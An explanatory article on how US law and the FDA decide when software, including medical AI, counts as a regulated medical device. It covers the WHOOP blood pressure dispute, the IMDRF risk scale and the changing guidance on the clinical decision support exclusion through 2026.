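# Software as a medical device: the FDA's definition and the line for AI that only informs clinical decisions

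## When software counts as a medical device

Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. Examples include a phone app that analyzes a heart tracing and a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the maker to submit such software for review before selling it. Plenty of other health software, such as appointment-booking tools and step counters, needs no review. In 2016 Congress also excluded from device regulation some software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient's care. Much medical AI is close to the boundary of that exclusion. A risk score or suggested diagnosis may be a regulated device or an unregulated aid, depending on what data the software uses, what it displays and who reads it.

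### The statute and the maker's intent

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (the Act), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, defines a medical device. It lists articles such as instruments, machines and implants, and ends with any other "similar or related article". Such an article is a device if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It is also a device if it is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The definition excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, which separates devices from drugs. It also excludes the software functions described in section 520(o), which Congress added to the Act through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

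Apart from the clause on chemical action, the definition does not depend on how a product works. A neural network and a printed chart can have the same status if their makers intend them for the same purpose. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) illustrates this with an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is not a device if its maker offers it for general lighting, but if the maker promotes it as a light source for doctors examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, a conventional medical device for looking into the eye.

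Intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labeling, rather than what the maker privately has in mind, under the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA can infer that intent from labeling claims, advertising and what a sales representative tells a customer. It can also infer it from the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, so a maker cannot avoid regulation just by keeping quiet about an obvious medical purpose. The FDA added the words about design in 2021, and the preamble quoted in Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) describes them as reflecting longstanding policy.

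How customers use the product matters less. A company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can be evidence of intent. But if the FDA has authorized a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the company's knowledge that clinicians use it in some other way does not alone give the device a new intended use.

Who makes the software also matters. A company does not become a device manufacturer just because medical apps can run on its phones or because it owns an app store. The FDA also excludes licensed practitioners who write an app solely for use in their own practice, including a group practice, but a doctor who promotes such an app to other doctors is generally a manufacturer.

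### Software on its own and software inside a machine

The term SaMD comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) defines it as software "intended to be used for one or more medical purposes" that achieves them "without being part of a hardware medical device". According to the notes to the definition, SaMD can run on ordinary computers, servers and phones, can be a mobile app, and can exchange data with medical hardware. "Without being part of" means the hardware does not need the software to achieve its own medical purpose. Software whose purpose is to drive a hardware device is not SaMD.

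The FDA's *What are examples of Software as a Medical Device?* applies the test to some less obvious cases. The code that runs an infusion pump's motor is not SaMD, even if it is sold separately, because the pump cannot work without it. Treatment planning software that supplies figures to a linear accelerator, a radiation therapy machine, is SaMD even though the machine acts on those figures. A program that diagnoses a condition using the motion sensor in a consumer camera is also SaMD.

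Companies also use software to make and maintain devices. FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* treats this as a third type, separate from SaMD and the software inside a device. One example is a program that monitors an X-ray tube's performance so that a technician can replace the tube in time. The IMDRF does not count maintaining a machine as a medical purpose.

The term SaMD describes a product's form but does not settle its status under US law, which depends on whether the product is a "device" under section 201(h). Pump firmware is not SaMD, but the FDA regulates it as part of a device. The IMDRF's definition of SaMD also covers software that aids diagnosis or offers a prognosis, which is broad enough to include decision support that Congress has excluded from the US definition of a device. A buyer of a product labeled SaMD therefore still has to ask whether it is a device under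 the Act and, if so, whether the FDA has authorized it.

### Three legal positions

The FDA decides separately whether each function of a product is a medical device. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", so a program that stores, transfers and analyzes data has three. Under section 520(o)(2) of the Act, the FDA may not regulate a non-device software function as a device just because the product also has a device function. A hospital's record system can therefore contain one regulated function among dozens of unregulated ones. But the FDA may consider how an unregulated function affects the safety and effectiveness of a regulated one.

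The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* sorts software functions into three legal categories. Some functions, such as playing music to help people relax, are not devices, so device law does not apply to them.

Other software falls under enforcement discretion, which means the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements against it, although the legal definition may well cover it. The maker does not have to register the software or submit it for review. This category includes medication reminders, charts of a person's vital signs over time, and checklists that turn common symptoms into a list of possible conditions. In practice, this is much the same as not being a device, but the legal footing is weaker. Enforcement discretion rests on guidance, which binds neither the agency nor the public and which the FDA can revise without going back to Congress.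 *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a legal commentary on the FDA's latest software guidance, points out that the agency can change its mind. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), an explainer from the National Institutes of Health, advises innovators to document thoroughly why they think their product qualifies, in case a regulator asks later.

The remaining functions are devices that the FDA actively regulates because a malfunction could endanger a patient. The FDA's examples include apps that record the heart's electrical signal through a sensor attached to a phone, and software that analyzes a picture of a skin lesion and reports how risky it is. Another is software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate and blood pressure. The FDA actively oversees this software because it makes a prediction,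 whereas software that only charted the same readings would normally fall under enforcement discretion.

Devices under active regulation fall into three classes. Class I is for devices where general controls are enough for "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* (2010). General controls include registration, good manufacturing practice and reporting of adverse events. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and adds special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device. Class III covers high-risk devices.

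FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* matches these classes to the main routes to market:

- Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the Act. The maker has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- De Novo classification is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no such predecessor. Once the FDA has classified one, later makers can use it as the comparison for their own 510(k).
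- Most Class III devices need premarket approval, in which the device has to stand on its own evidence.

"Authorization" covers all three outcomes. Only premarket approval ends in an "approval", though press releases often use that word for any of the three. Most Class I devices and some Class II devices are exempt from review before sale, but they are still regulated as devices and subject to general controls.

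### One heart-rate program, three claims

Suppose a company markets a program for runners who want to see their heart rate during a workout, using a sensor in a wristband. Section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Act excludes software from the definition of a device if its maker means it to help people live healthily, as long as that purpose has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. *General Wellness* (2026), FDA's January 6 guidance on low-risk wellness products, gives a similar example of software that is not a device function. That software only records workouts and energy expenditure so that users can look after their cardiovascular health.

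Unlike the program, the wristband is not covered by the statutory exclusion. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the exclusion covers software, while wellness products that are not software rely on enforcement discretion. The FDA extends that discretion to products that are intended only for general wellness and pose a low risk, such as a portable pulse monitor for exercise and hiking. The company may mention a disease, within limits. For example, it can tell runners that exercise, alongside other healthy habits, "may help reduce the risk of" high blood pressure, because the link between the two is generally accepted.

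Now the company adds an alert for a possible arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. The sensor may be the same, but the program now has a diagnostic purpose, and naming a specific condition is enough to take it out of the wellness policy. The FDA would compare it with existing software for interpreting heart tracings, which it regulates as a device whether it runs on a phone or a desktop computer. A vaguer message might stay within the policy, because the FDA's guidance lets a wellness product tell users that seeing a health care professional could be helpful when a reading falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use. The message must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or include a clinical threshold, and it must not be part of ongoing monitoring to manage a condition. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will be told that they might want to see a doctor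 but not why.

Finally, the company has the program adjust the dose of a heart drug according to the patient's pulse. This is treatment, and the FDA gives medication dosing as an example of a use that no wellness product can have. If the program shows a suggested dose to a clinician, it is still SaMD in form, and the company may ask whether the exclusion for decision support applies. If the program sends the new dose straight to an infusion pump, the company can no longer claim that exclusion. The FDA lists software that alters a pump's settings among the functions it actively regulates. Such a program would arguably no longer be SaMD, since its purpose is to drive hardware, but it would certainly be a device.

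Adding a regulated function to the product does not turn the original pulse display into a device, although the FDA could check whether a fault in the display might interfere with the alert or the dosing.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

Real products are harder to classify because companies and regulators can disagree about what a measurement is for. WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, sold a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that estimated users' systolic and diastolic blood pressure daily. WHOOP had no authorization for the feature and argued that the statutory exclusion for wellness software covered it. On July 14, 2025, the FDA rejected that argument in a public *Warning Letter* (2025).

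The FDA argued mainly that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high and low blood pressure, whatever the company says about it. It noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labeling did not mention diagnosing either condition. It also cited the promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights" on WHOOP's website and the app's green, yellow and orange gauge, which indicated a target range for the reading. The FDA did not think WHOOP's disclaimers outweighed this evidence, particularly since some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

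The FDA also argued that the feature was too risky for the wellness policy, which covers only low-risk products. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone with hypertension who gets a falsely low reading may feel reassured and put off treatment, which could lead to stroke or heart failure. On this view, the policy would not have covered the feature even if its only purpose had been wellness.

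The letter came at an odd time, because the health secretary had told Congress less than a month earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and WHOOP was among the products at issue (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). In August, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company would not disable its blood pressure feature.

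In January 2026 the FDA largely gave up the position it had taken in its warning letter to WHOOP. Under new guidance, a product that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation with a non-invasive sensor can be a wellness product if the output is solely for wellness. The product must not guide clinical action or claim to replace an authorized device, and any values that look like clinical ones need validation. One of the guidance's examples, a wristband that uses an optical sensor to report blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse, is very close to what WHOOP was selling. Gonzalez and Newberger concluded that the guidance "guts" the warning letter, and they thought the agency had invented the letter's idea of an inherent association.

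Under the new policy, a product still loses wellness status if its maker calls it "medical or clinical grade", refers to a specific disease or includes a diagnostic threshold. WHOOP's 2025 marketing would probably have failed on the first ground alone. The same optical estimate of blood pressure can therefore be a wellness feature if the maker presents it as context for sleep and recovery, but an unauthorized medical device if the maker offers it for monitoring hypertension.

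An acceptable wellness claim does not always bring a product under the policy, though. The FDA also describes a wearable that uses microneedles to estimate blood glucose for people without diabetes who are curious about how they respond to food. The needles pierce the skin, so the product is not low risk and the policy does not cover it. A product's technology has little bearing on whether it meets the definition of a device, but it can determine whether the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for devices.

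Gonzalez and Newberger find the new policy inconsistent on numbers because a maker may show validated clinical values but no diagnostic thresholds, and has to work out a "wellness" range that somehow differs from the clinical one. The law firm ArentFox Schiff adds, in *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), that it is unclear how much validation is enough. The FDA's own argument about false reassurance also still needs a better answer. Validation makes a wrong reading less likely, but a "wellness" label does not protect a user with undiagnosed hypertension who gets one.

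WHOOP's case ended on June 17, 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the FDA wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the device statutory and regulatory requirements" against the feature, citing both the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labeling. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* treated this as a victory. It was one commercially, but WHOOP had asked for a broader legal outcome. The FDA did not agree that the feature falls outside the definition of a device, and it limited the letter to the product as modified, so a new claim or a redesigned gauge could reopen the question.

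## Informing, driving and treating: the international scale

WHOOP and the FDA disagreed about whether device law applied to a product. Regulators also need to rank software that clearly is a medical device, because a program that stores old blood pressure readings can do far less harm than one that diagnoses strokes. In 2014 the IMDRF, the group of regulators that defined SaMD, published a scale that ranks software by how much its output matters to a health care decision and how serious the patient's condition is. The FDA once included the scale in a draft of its decision support policy, so people can easily mistake it for the American test of what counts as a device.

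IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12, sets out the scale. An FDA official led the working group, which included industry groups and regulators from seven other countries, according to The National Law Review (2014). The group called its work a "possible framework" and stressed that the categories are not a regulatory classification. Each country's law still determines what a maker has to do, and Category II in N12 does not necessarily correspond to Class II in US law.

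### Three levels and three kinds of condition

Under N12, the maker writes a statement of what the software is for and assigns the output to one of three levels:

- Software treats or diagnoses if its output "will be used to take an immediate or near term action". It may deliver therapy, for example through a connected device, or it may diagnose, screen for or detect a disease.
- Software drives clinical management if its output will "guide next diagnostics or next treatment interventions". This level covers aids to treatment and diagnosis, triage, spotting early signs of a disease and helping to predict the risk of one.
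- Software informs clinical management if its output "will not trigger an immediate or near term action". It may set out the options for treating or diagnosing a condition, or collect relevant clinical information in one place.

The maker also states what kind of condition the software is for:

- In a critical condition, accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is "vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration of health", or to limit harm to public health. The disease is typically life-threatening and needs major treatment, sometimes urgently. The patients may be fragile, as children are.
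- In a serious condition, accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary interventions such as biopsies, or timely treatment matters for limiting irreversible long-term harm. The disease is often curable, and the user normally has time to notice a wrong recommendation.
- In a non-serious condition, accuracy is "important but not critical" for preventing such harm. The disease progresses slowly and predictably, and needs only minor treatment.

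Two further rules can put software in a higher category. If lay people will use it for a serious condition without help from specialists, the condition counts as critical. If the maker claims several uses, the software takes the highest category that any of them would receive.

### The table and its examples

The two factors combine into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The examples below come from the IMDRF, which gives none for two of the nine cells.

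| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV: analyzes scans to tell a stroke caused by a blockage from one caused by bleeding | III: plans radiation therapy for a particular tumor | II: scores the risk of stroke or heart disease |
| Serious | III: detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper | II: calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | I: stores past blood pressure readings for a clinician's later review |
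| Non-serious | II: no example | I: guides the next diagnostic step for astigmatism | I: no example |

The stroke program is in Category IV because doctors have to choose a treatment quickly and the right choice depends on the type of stroke. The radiation planner is also used for a life-threatening disease, but it counts as an aid because it only supplies settings for the machine that delivers the treatment. The sleep app counts as treatment because it acts on the sleeper directly, even though it only plays a sound.

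Moving one column to the right lowers the category by one, except from driving to informing in the bottom row, where both are Category I. The line between driving and informing therefore affects the category only for serious and critical conditions.

### How the scale differs from the US test

Software that only informs clinical decisions is still a medical device under N12. It is in Category II if the patient's condition is critical and Category I otherwise. Under US law, the first step is to determine whether software is a device at all, and some decision support software is not.

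FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, lists the four criteria that Congress set for this exclusion, all of which software must meet. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for them independently. None of the criteria mentions how serious the disease is or uses the three IMDRF levels.

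The FDA's guidance and N12 share several examples, so the two approaches can be compared case by case. The cancer drug list in the last row appears only in the FDA's guidance, and its category follows from N12's definitions.

| Software | Category under N12 | Status under the FDA's 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tells types of stroke apart on a scan | IV (diagnose, critical) | Device: analyzes an image and gives a specific diagnosis |
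| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient | II (drive, serious) | Device: not for a professional, and time-critical |
| Counts cells on digital slides | I (inform, serious) | Device: analyzes an image and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Scores the risk of heart disease | II (inform, critical) | Enforcement discretion for some long-term scores; a regulated device if it predicts the next 24 hours |
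| Ranks cancer drugs for a clinician to consider | II (inform, critical) | Not a device if the clinician can check the basis |

Cell counting is in N12's lowest category, Category I, but the FDA regulates it, at least when its purpose is to identify patients with low white blood cell counts. The drug list concerns a life-threatening disease and ranks higher under N12, yet it can fall outside US device law completely. A company therefore cannot argue that its product is exempt in the United States because it is in Category I, and a product in a higher category can still qualify for the exclusion.

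The insulin calculator is a device under both approaches, but they differ on whether its use is time-critical. The IMDRF classed the condition it addresses as serious because treatment is "not normally expected to be time critical". The FDA's nearly identical example fails the US test partly because it "supports time-critical decision-making".

The FDA and the IMDRF disagree more about risk prediction. N12's definition of driving includes helping to predict the risk of a disease. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test, provided a professional uses it and it otherwise meets the criteria. The FDA still actively regulates the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Both versions predict risk, so both would count as driving under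 N12, and the shorter time frame would affect only how the IMDRF rates the condition.

The two approaches differ most over transparency. In N12, the IMDRF lists "transparency of the inputs, outputs and methods" among the things that can affect patient safety, but states that transparency does not influence the category. In US law, it can decide whether a product is a device. The FDA describes two programs that each rank treatments using outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The cancer program gives the clinician the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is not a device. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

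There is a case for leaving transparency out of a scale of impact, since publishing a program's methods does not make a wrong cancer recommendation less harmful, although it may make a doctor more likely to catch the mistake. N12 partly accounts for that likelihood by considering how much time the user has. It defines a serious condition partly as one where the user can detect erroneous recommendations, while urgency in a critical condition may leave little chance to reflect. The FDA reasons similarly about urgent decisions, but in the United States urgency disqualifies the software from the exclusion, whereas under N12 it can raise the category.

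### The line between informing and driving

Whether software meets the condition that its output "will not trigger an immediate or near term action" depends on how people respond to that output. Suppose a clinic receives a monthly list of its patients' stroke risks. The list informs decisions if doctors look at it during routine appointments, but it triggers near-term action if the clinic phones everyone above a certain score the afternoon the list arrives.

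N12 avoids this problem by basing the category on the maker's statement of intended use. In effect, "no near-term action" describes what the maker says users will do with the output, so one clinic's habit of phoning patients would not change the category. This makes the scale workable, since a maker has to categorize its product before it has any users, but the category can be a poor guide to what happens in practice.

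The IMDRF's own examples suggest that even the working group that drew the line between informing and driving found it hard to apply. Predicting risk is supposed to count as driving, and the group classified a colorectal cancer risk score that way, but it classified the stroke and heart disease score as informing. It classified a migraine risk score as driving, even though it said the information "will not trigger an immediate or near term action", which is the definition of informing.

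Some of these inconsistencies don't change the category. The migraine score is in Category I either way. The explanation for the stroke score describes a condition that is not time-critical, but driving in a serious condition would also have put the score in Category II. In other cases the choice does change the category, as with a program that anticipates asthma episodes, which is in Category I as informing but would be in Category II as driving.

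The IMDRF put a program for elderly patients with several chronic illnesses in Category I, as informing in a serious condition. The program takes data from wearable sensors, identifies a fast heart rate or signs of respiratory infection, and alerts caregivers. But identifying early signs of disease is part of the definition of driving. These patients are also arguably fragile, and the rule for lay users applies if the caregivers are relatives without specialist support. On that reading, the program drives care in a critical condition and belongs in Category III.

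Because the line is this loose, a maker has some room to choose its software's category through wording. In N12's two skin lesion examples, software that identifies a lesion as malignant or benign is in Category IV, while software that photographs a lesion or monitors its growth, to supplement other information a clinician uses to make the same diagnosis, is in Category III. These programs do different things, but a company could try to move the first into Category III by describing it as an aid to diagnosis, without changing the algorithm. Describing it as a source of information would put it in Category II.

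N12's main protection against this is that the statement must be accurate and complete, but how well that works depends on the regulator. The FDA can look past a maker's wording to the product's design, as it did with WHOOP. A program that shows a red alert and a button for ordering a test would be hard to present as merely informative. But if a plain risk score has two plausible descriptions, the maker's choice of words could well determine how it is classified.

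When the FDA tried to use this line in 2019, a critic quoted by MobiHealthNews (2019) called it "a distinction without substance", arguing that guiding a clinical decision is the same as providing recommendations for one. That goes too far for the clear cases, since an archive of blood pressure readings differs from a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first, but it is a fair criticism for much decision support. A screen that suggests three drugs and puts one at the top could be informing a doctor of the options or aiding treatment, and N12's definitions do not settle which.

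### What the 2025 document adds

In January 2025, the IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, to supplement N12, not replace it. EFPIA's *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024), a submission from the European pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reported "widespread confusion" about whether the draft replaced N12 and proposed a clarifying sentence. The final text contains almost the same sentence, describing N81 as a document that "supplements and elaborates on" the earlier framework.

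N81 applies to all medical device software, including software inside a machine, which N12 left out. It gives makers a longer list of features to describe when they assess risk:

- The maker should explain when the output arrives in the course of care, and which other steps depend on it.
- Autonomy ranges from output that a user merely considers to output that affects care without anyone's intervention.
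- Explainability has three grades, from a "black box" to logic that the user can fully evaluate.
- The maker should also describe how the software changes after release, including whether it updates itself.

Transparency thus becomes part of describing a product's risk, even though it still has no place in N12's table.

N81 illustrates these features with two programs that provide therapy to relieve pain. One is for cancer patients who also take prescribed painkillers, and the other is for people with osteoarthritis who cannot take other pain medication. The IMDRF reasons that the osteoarthritis program could carry more risk because its users have no alternative if it fails, even though ranking by disease would put the cancer program higher.

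The longest example is a program that searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows a clinician those who score above a threshold. The IMDRF considers the risk fairly low because nothing is urgent and the clinician can check the patient's other data. It also points out that the clinician never sees the patients below the threshold, so nobody reviews the cases that the software wrongly filtered out.

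The same example shows that N81 has not settled the older question of which level a program belongs to. N81 calls the program "a primary diagnostic", then a tool to aid diagnosis, and also describes its output as a workflow recommendation for further testing. If prediabetes counts as non-serious, the first description would put the program in Category II under N12 and the second in Category I.

EFPIA had asked the working group to explain how N12's categories correspond to the new list of features. N81 does not map one to the other. Its stated aim is to show how someone could arrive at a category "without prescribing a single 'correct' and universal category". That is reasonable for a document meant to work under many countries' laws, but a manufacturer can't use it to settle whether its product informs or drives.

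### The scale's standing at the FDA

The FDA has endorsed N12's framework but has never written it into US regulations, as Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains. It came closest in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), a draft for public comment. The draft used the scale in two ways, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls Its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software* (2019).

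The first was to interpret the third of the four criteria, which covers recommendations to a professional. Hogan Lovells (2019) reported that the FDA would treat only software that informs clinical management as decision support. Software that drove clinical management could then not qualify for the exclusion, however clear its explanations were. The critic in MobiHealthNews objected to this interpretation and predicted that it would not survive legal scrutiny. His objection has some force, because the statute refers to "supporting or providing recommendations" and does not mention near-term action.

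The draft also used the scale to decide which devices the FDA would leave alone. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), it proposed enforcement discretion for patient software only if the software informed clinical management of a non-serious condition and let patients evaluate the basis for its recommendations. This was a more natural use of N12, since the products being ranked were already devices.

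The final guidance of September 2022 dropped both uses. Reagan and Bassett, in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology with Implications*, noted that the FDA had removed every reference to the IMDRF's framework, along with the risk-based enforcement discretion. They expected many "grey area" products to face device requirements as a result.

The 2026 guidance mentions N12 again, but only in one sentence that refers readers to it for "additional information regarding risk categorization". The FDA does not use the levels or the table to decide what is a device. Its reading of the third criterion covers software that aims to "enhance, inform and/or influence a health care decision". This wording is broader than N12's lowest level, since software can influence a decision that a doctor makes within the hour, but a reader who knows N12 could take it as a reference to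 that level.

On January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew another document it had adopted from the IMDRF, a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of SaMD, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The decision support guidance issued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn guidance among the FDA's "existing policies" and links to the copy on the IMDRF's website.

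## The 2016 exclusion for decision support and how the FDA's reading has changed

In the United States, whether decision support software counts as a medical device depends on section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act. Congress added this section through the 21st Century Cures Act, signed into law on December 13, 2016. It is the last of five exclusions for software. The other four cover administrative work, healthy lifestyles, electronic patient records, and the transfer or display of test results and other device data. The wording of the decision support exclusion has not changed since 2016, but the FDA has published five versions of its interpretation.

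### What Congress wrote

The official text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, contains four conditions, which the FDA numbers as criteria:

1. The software function must not be intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as a heart monitor.
2. It must be intended to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
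3. It must be intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

A function must meet all four criteria, and strong evidence does not make up for missing one. At a town hall in March 2026, an FDA official took a question about software that analyzes a short voice recording and makes recommendations to a clinician about mental illness, using a method validated in a peer-reviewed study. According to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), he answered that the software would probably fail criteria 1 and 2 despite the published validation, because a voice recording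 is a signal or pattern.

All four criteria concern the maker's intent. Software does not become a device because a doctor accepts every suggestion without opening the explanation, although a design that discourages opening it could be evidence of that intent. Software that fails a criterion is a device only if it meets the ordinary definition in section 201(h).

### Software the exclusion does not protect

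Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*, an early commentary on the Act, noted that the FDA had kept several ways to regulate software that Congress had just exempted. In the firm's view, many decision support functions were still open to regulation.

The most important limit is that the user must be a professional. The FDA defines this broadly to include nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists as well as doctors, provided a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies them. Patients and caregivers do not count, and the FDA considers software that gives them recommendations to meet the definition of a device.

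A company might sell neurologists a program that ranks migraine drugs for a patient and shows the trial evidence for each. If the program meets all four criteria, it is not a device. If the company offers the same ranking to patients through an app, the patient version is a device function, even though the algorithm and evidence are identical. The neurologists' version remains excluded because the FDA judges each function separately. Treating clinicians and patients differently fits criterion 4, since checking a recommendation usually takes training, but it is harder to justify for simple advice that a careful adult could check against a leaflet.

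Some patient software, such as symptom checklists, still avoids review under the FDA's other policies. Both drafts of the decision support guidance would have spared certain other consumer tools from review, but the FDA dropped that policy in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) treated the omission as more a change of form than of substance, because the FDA referred readers to its other policies. That is a fair reading for symptom checklists but less reassuring for the maker of an app that suggests treatments, and Covington considers the boundary between the two kinds of tool unsettled.

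Under section 520(o)(4), the FDA can still regulate high-risk software that meets the criteria for Class III. Such software is a device even if it meets all four decision support criteria, and the FDA does not have to issue an order first. Roughly, a device meets the Class III criteria if nobody can show that general and special controls are enough and the device passes one of two further tests. Its use must be life-sustaining or substantially important in preventing harm to health, or it must present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. New types of device also start in Class III by default, but the clause refers to the criteria for the class, so a program should not lose its exclusion just because it is new. The same subsection preserves the FDA's authority over software used in making and transfusing blood products.

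### The power to reclaim a function

The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, can also end the exclusion for a software function under section 520(o)(3) after finding that its use "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish that finding in the Federal Register with the reasons, the evidence and a proposed order, then allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing a final order. This power covers software for decision support, patient records and the display of device data, but not administrative or lifestyle software.

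The Secretary must consider four things:

- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the software did not perform as intended
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgment
- whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its output
- who will use it, and in what setting

The government appears never to have used this power. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists four final guidances and one final rule interpreting the five exclusions, and no order reclaiming excluded software. This evidence is indirect because such an order is not quite an interpretation, but it would be strange for a report on the risks of excluded software to omit one. The January 2026 guidance describes the power in a footnote and names no function that has lost its exclusion.

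Part of the reason may be that the FDA has had an easier option, which is to read one of the four criteria narrowly. A reclaiming order requires evidence of likely serious harm, but software that fails a criterion under the narrower reading was never excluded, so there is nothing to reclaim. Much of the argument since 2022 has been about whether the FDA read the criteria this way.

### Five versions of the guidance

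The FDA issued its first draft guidance on clinical decision support software in December 2017 and a revised draft in September 2019, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the slides for the agency's town hall (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

The 2019 draft, which borrowed the IMDRF's levels, also proposed risk-based enforcement discretion for some decision support that failed the criteria. With a separate policy for sorting products by risk, the FDA had less reason to read the exclusion broadly to spare a harmless product or narrowly to regulate a dangerous one.

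The FDA issued the final guidance on September 28, 2022, alongside revised policies on mobile apps and device data (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Significantly Revised Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, 2022). The FDA updated its examples based on its reviews of proposed software in the three years since the second draft, according to McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*.

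The final guidance was much stricter than the 2019 draft. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) concluded that various functions eligible for the exclusion under the draft no longer qualified. The final guidance also dropped the risk-based enforcement discretion. According to King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, software would now fail criterion 3 if it gave a risk score for a disease, a time-critical recommendation, or a single recommended option where the FDA wanted several. A program that told a doctor a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack was therefore a device, even if it explained the figure clearly.

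The FDA replaced this version on January 6, 2026. Commissioner Martin Makary announced the new one in a video and at the Consumer Electronics Show, saying the agency needed to "adapt with the times". He also promised a new regulatory framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger found unusual for more than minor changes.

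| Software | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a professional a single recommendation | Device: fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but under enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Gives a professional a long-term risk score | Device: fails criterion 3 | Under enforcement discretion if a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Supports a time-critical decision | Device: fails criterion 3 | Device: fails criterion 4 |
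| Gives recommendations to patients | Device, unless another policy spares it | Unchanged |

The two entries for enforcement discretion assume that the software meets the other three criteria. The change is large for the makers of that software, who no longer need authorization before selling it. The legal change is much smaller because, as Covington points out, the FDA did not alter its interpretation of the statute on single recommendations. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the agency had relied on enforcement discretion instead of widening its reading of criterion 3.

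On January 29 the FDA replaced the January 6 text with the current version. One difference is that the discussion of criterion 3 no longer uses the term "time-critical". The FDA had moved its condition on time-critical decisions from criterion 3 to criterion 4, but Gonzalez and Newberger noticed that the January 6 text still had one reference under criterion 3. At the March town hall, FDA staff presented the two January versions together without going through the differences.

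### What guidance can bind

These guidance documents are not law, and the FDA accepts that a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. The FDA therefore cannot penalize a company just for departing from the guidance. It would have to show that the product is a device under the Act and that the company broke the rules for devices. If the company contested this in court, the court would decide what the Act means.

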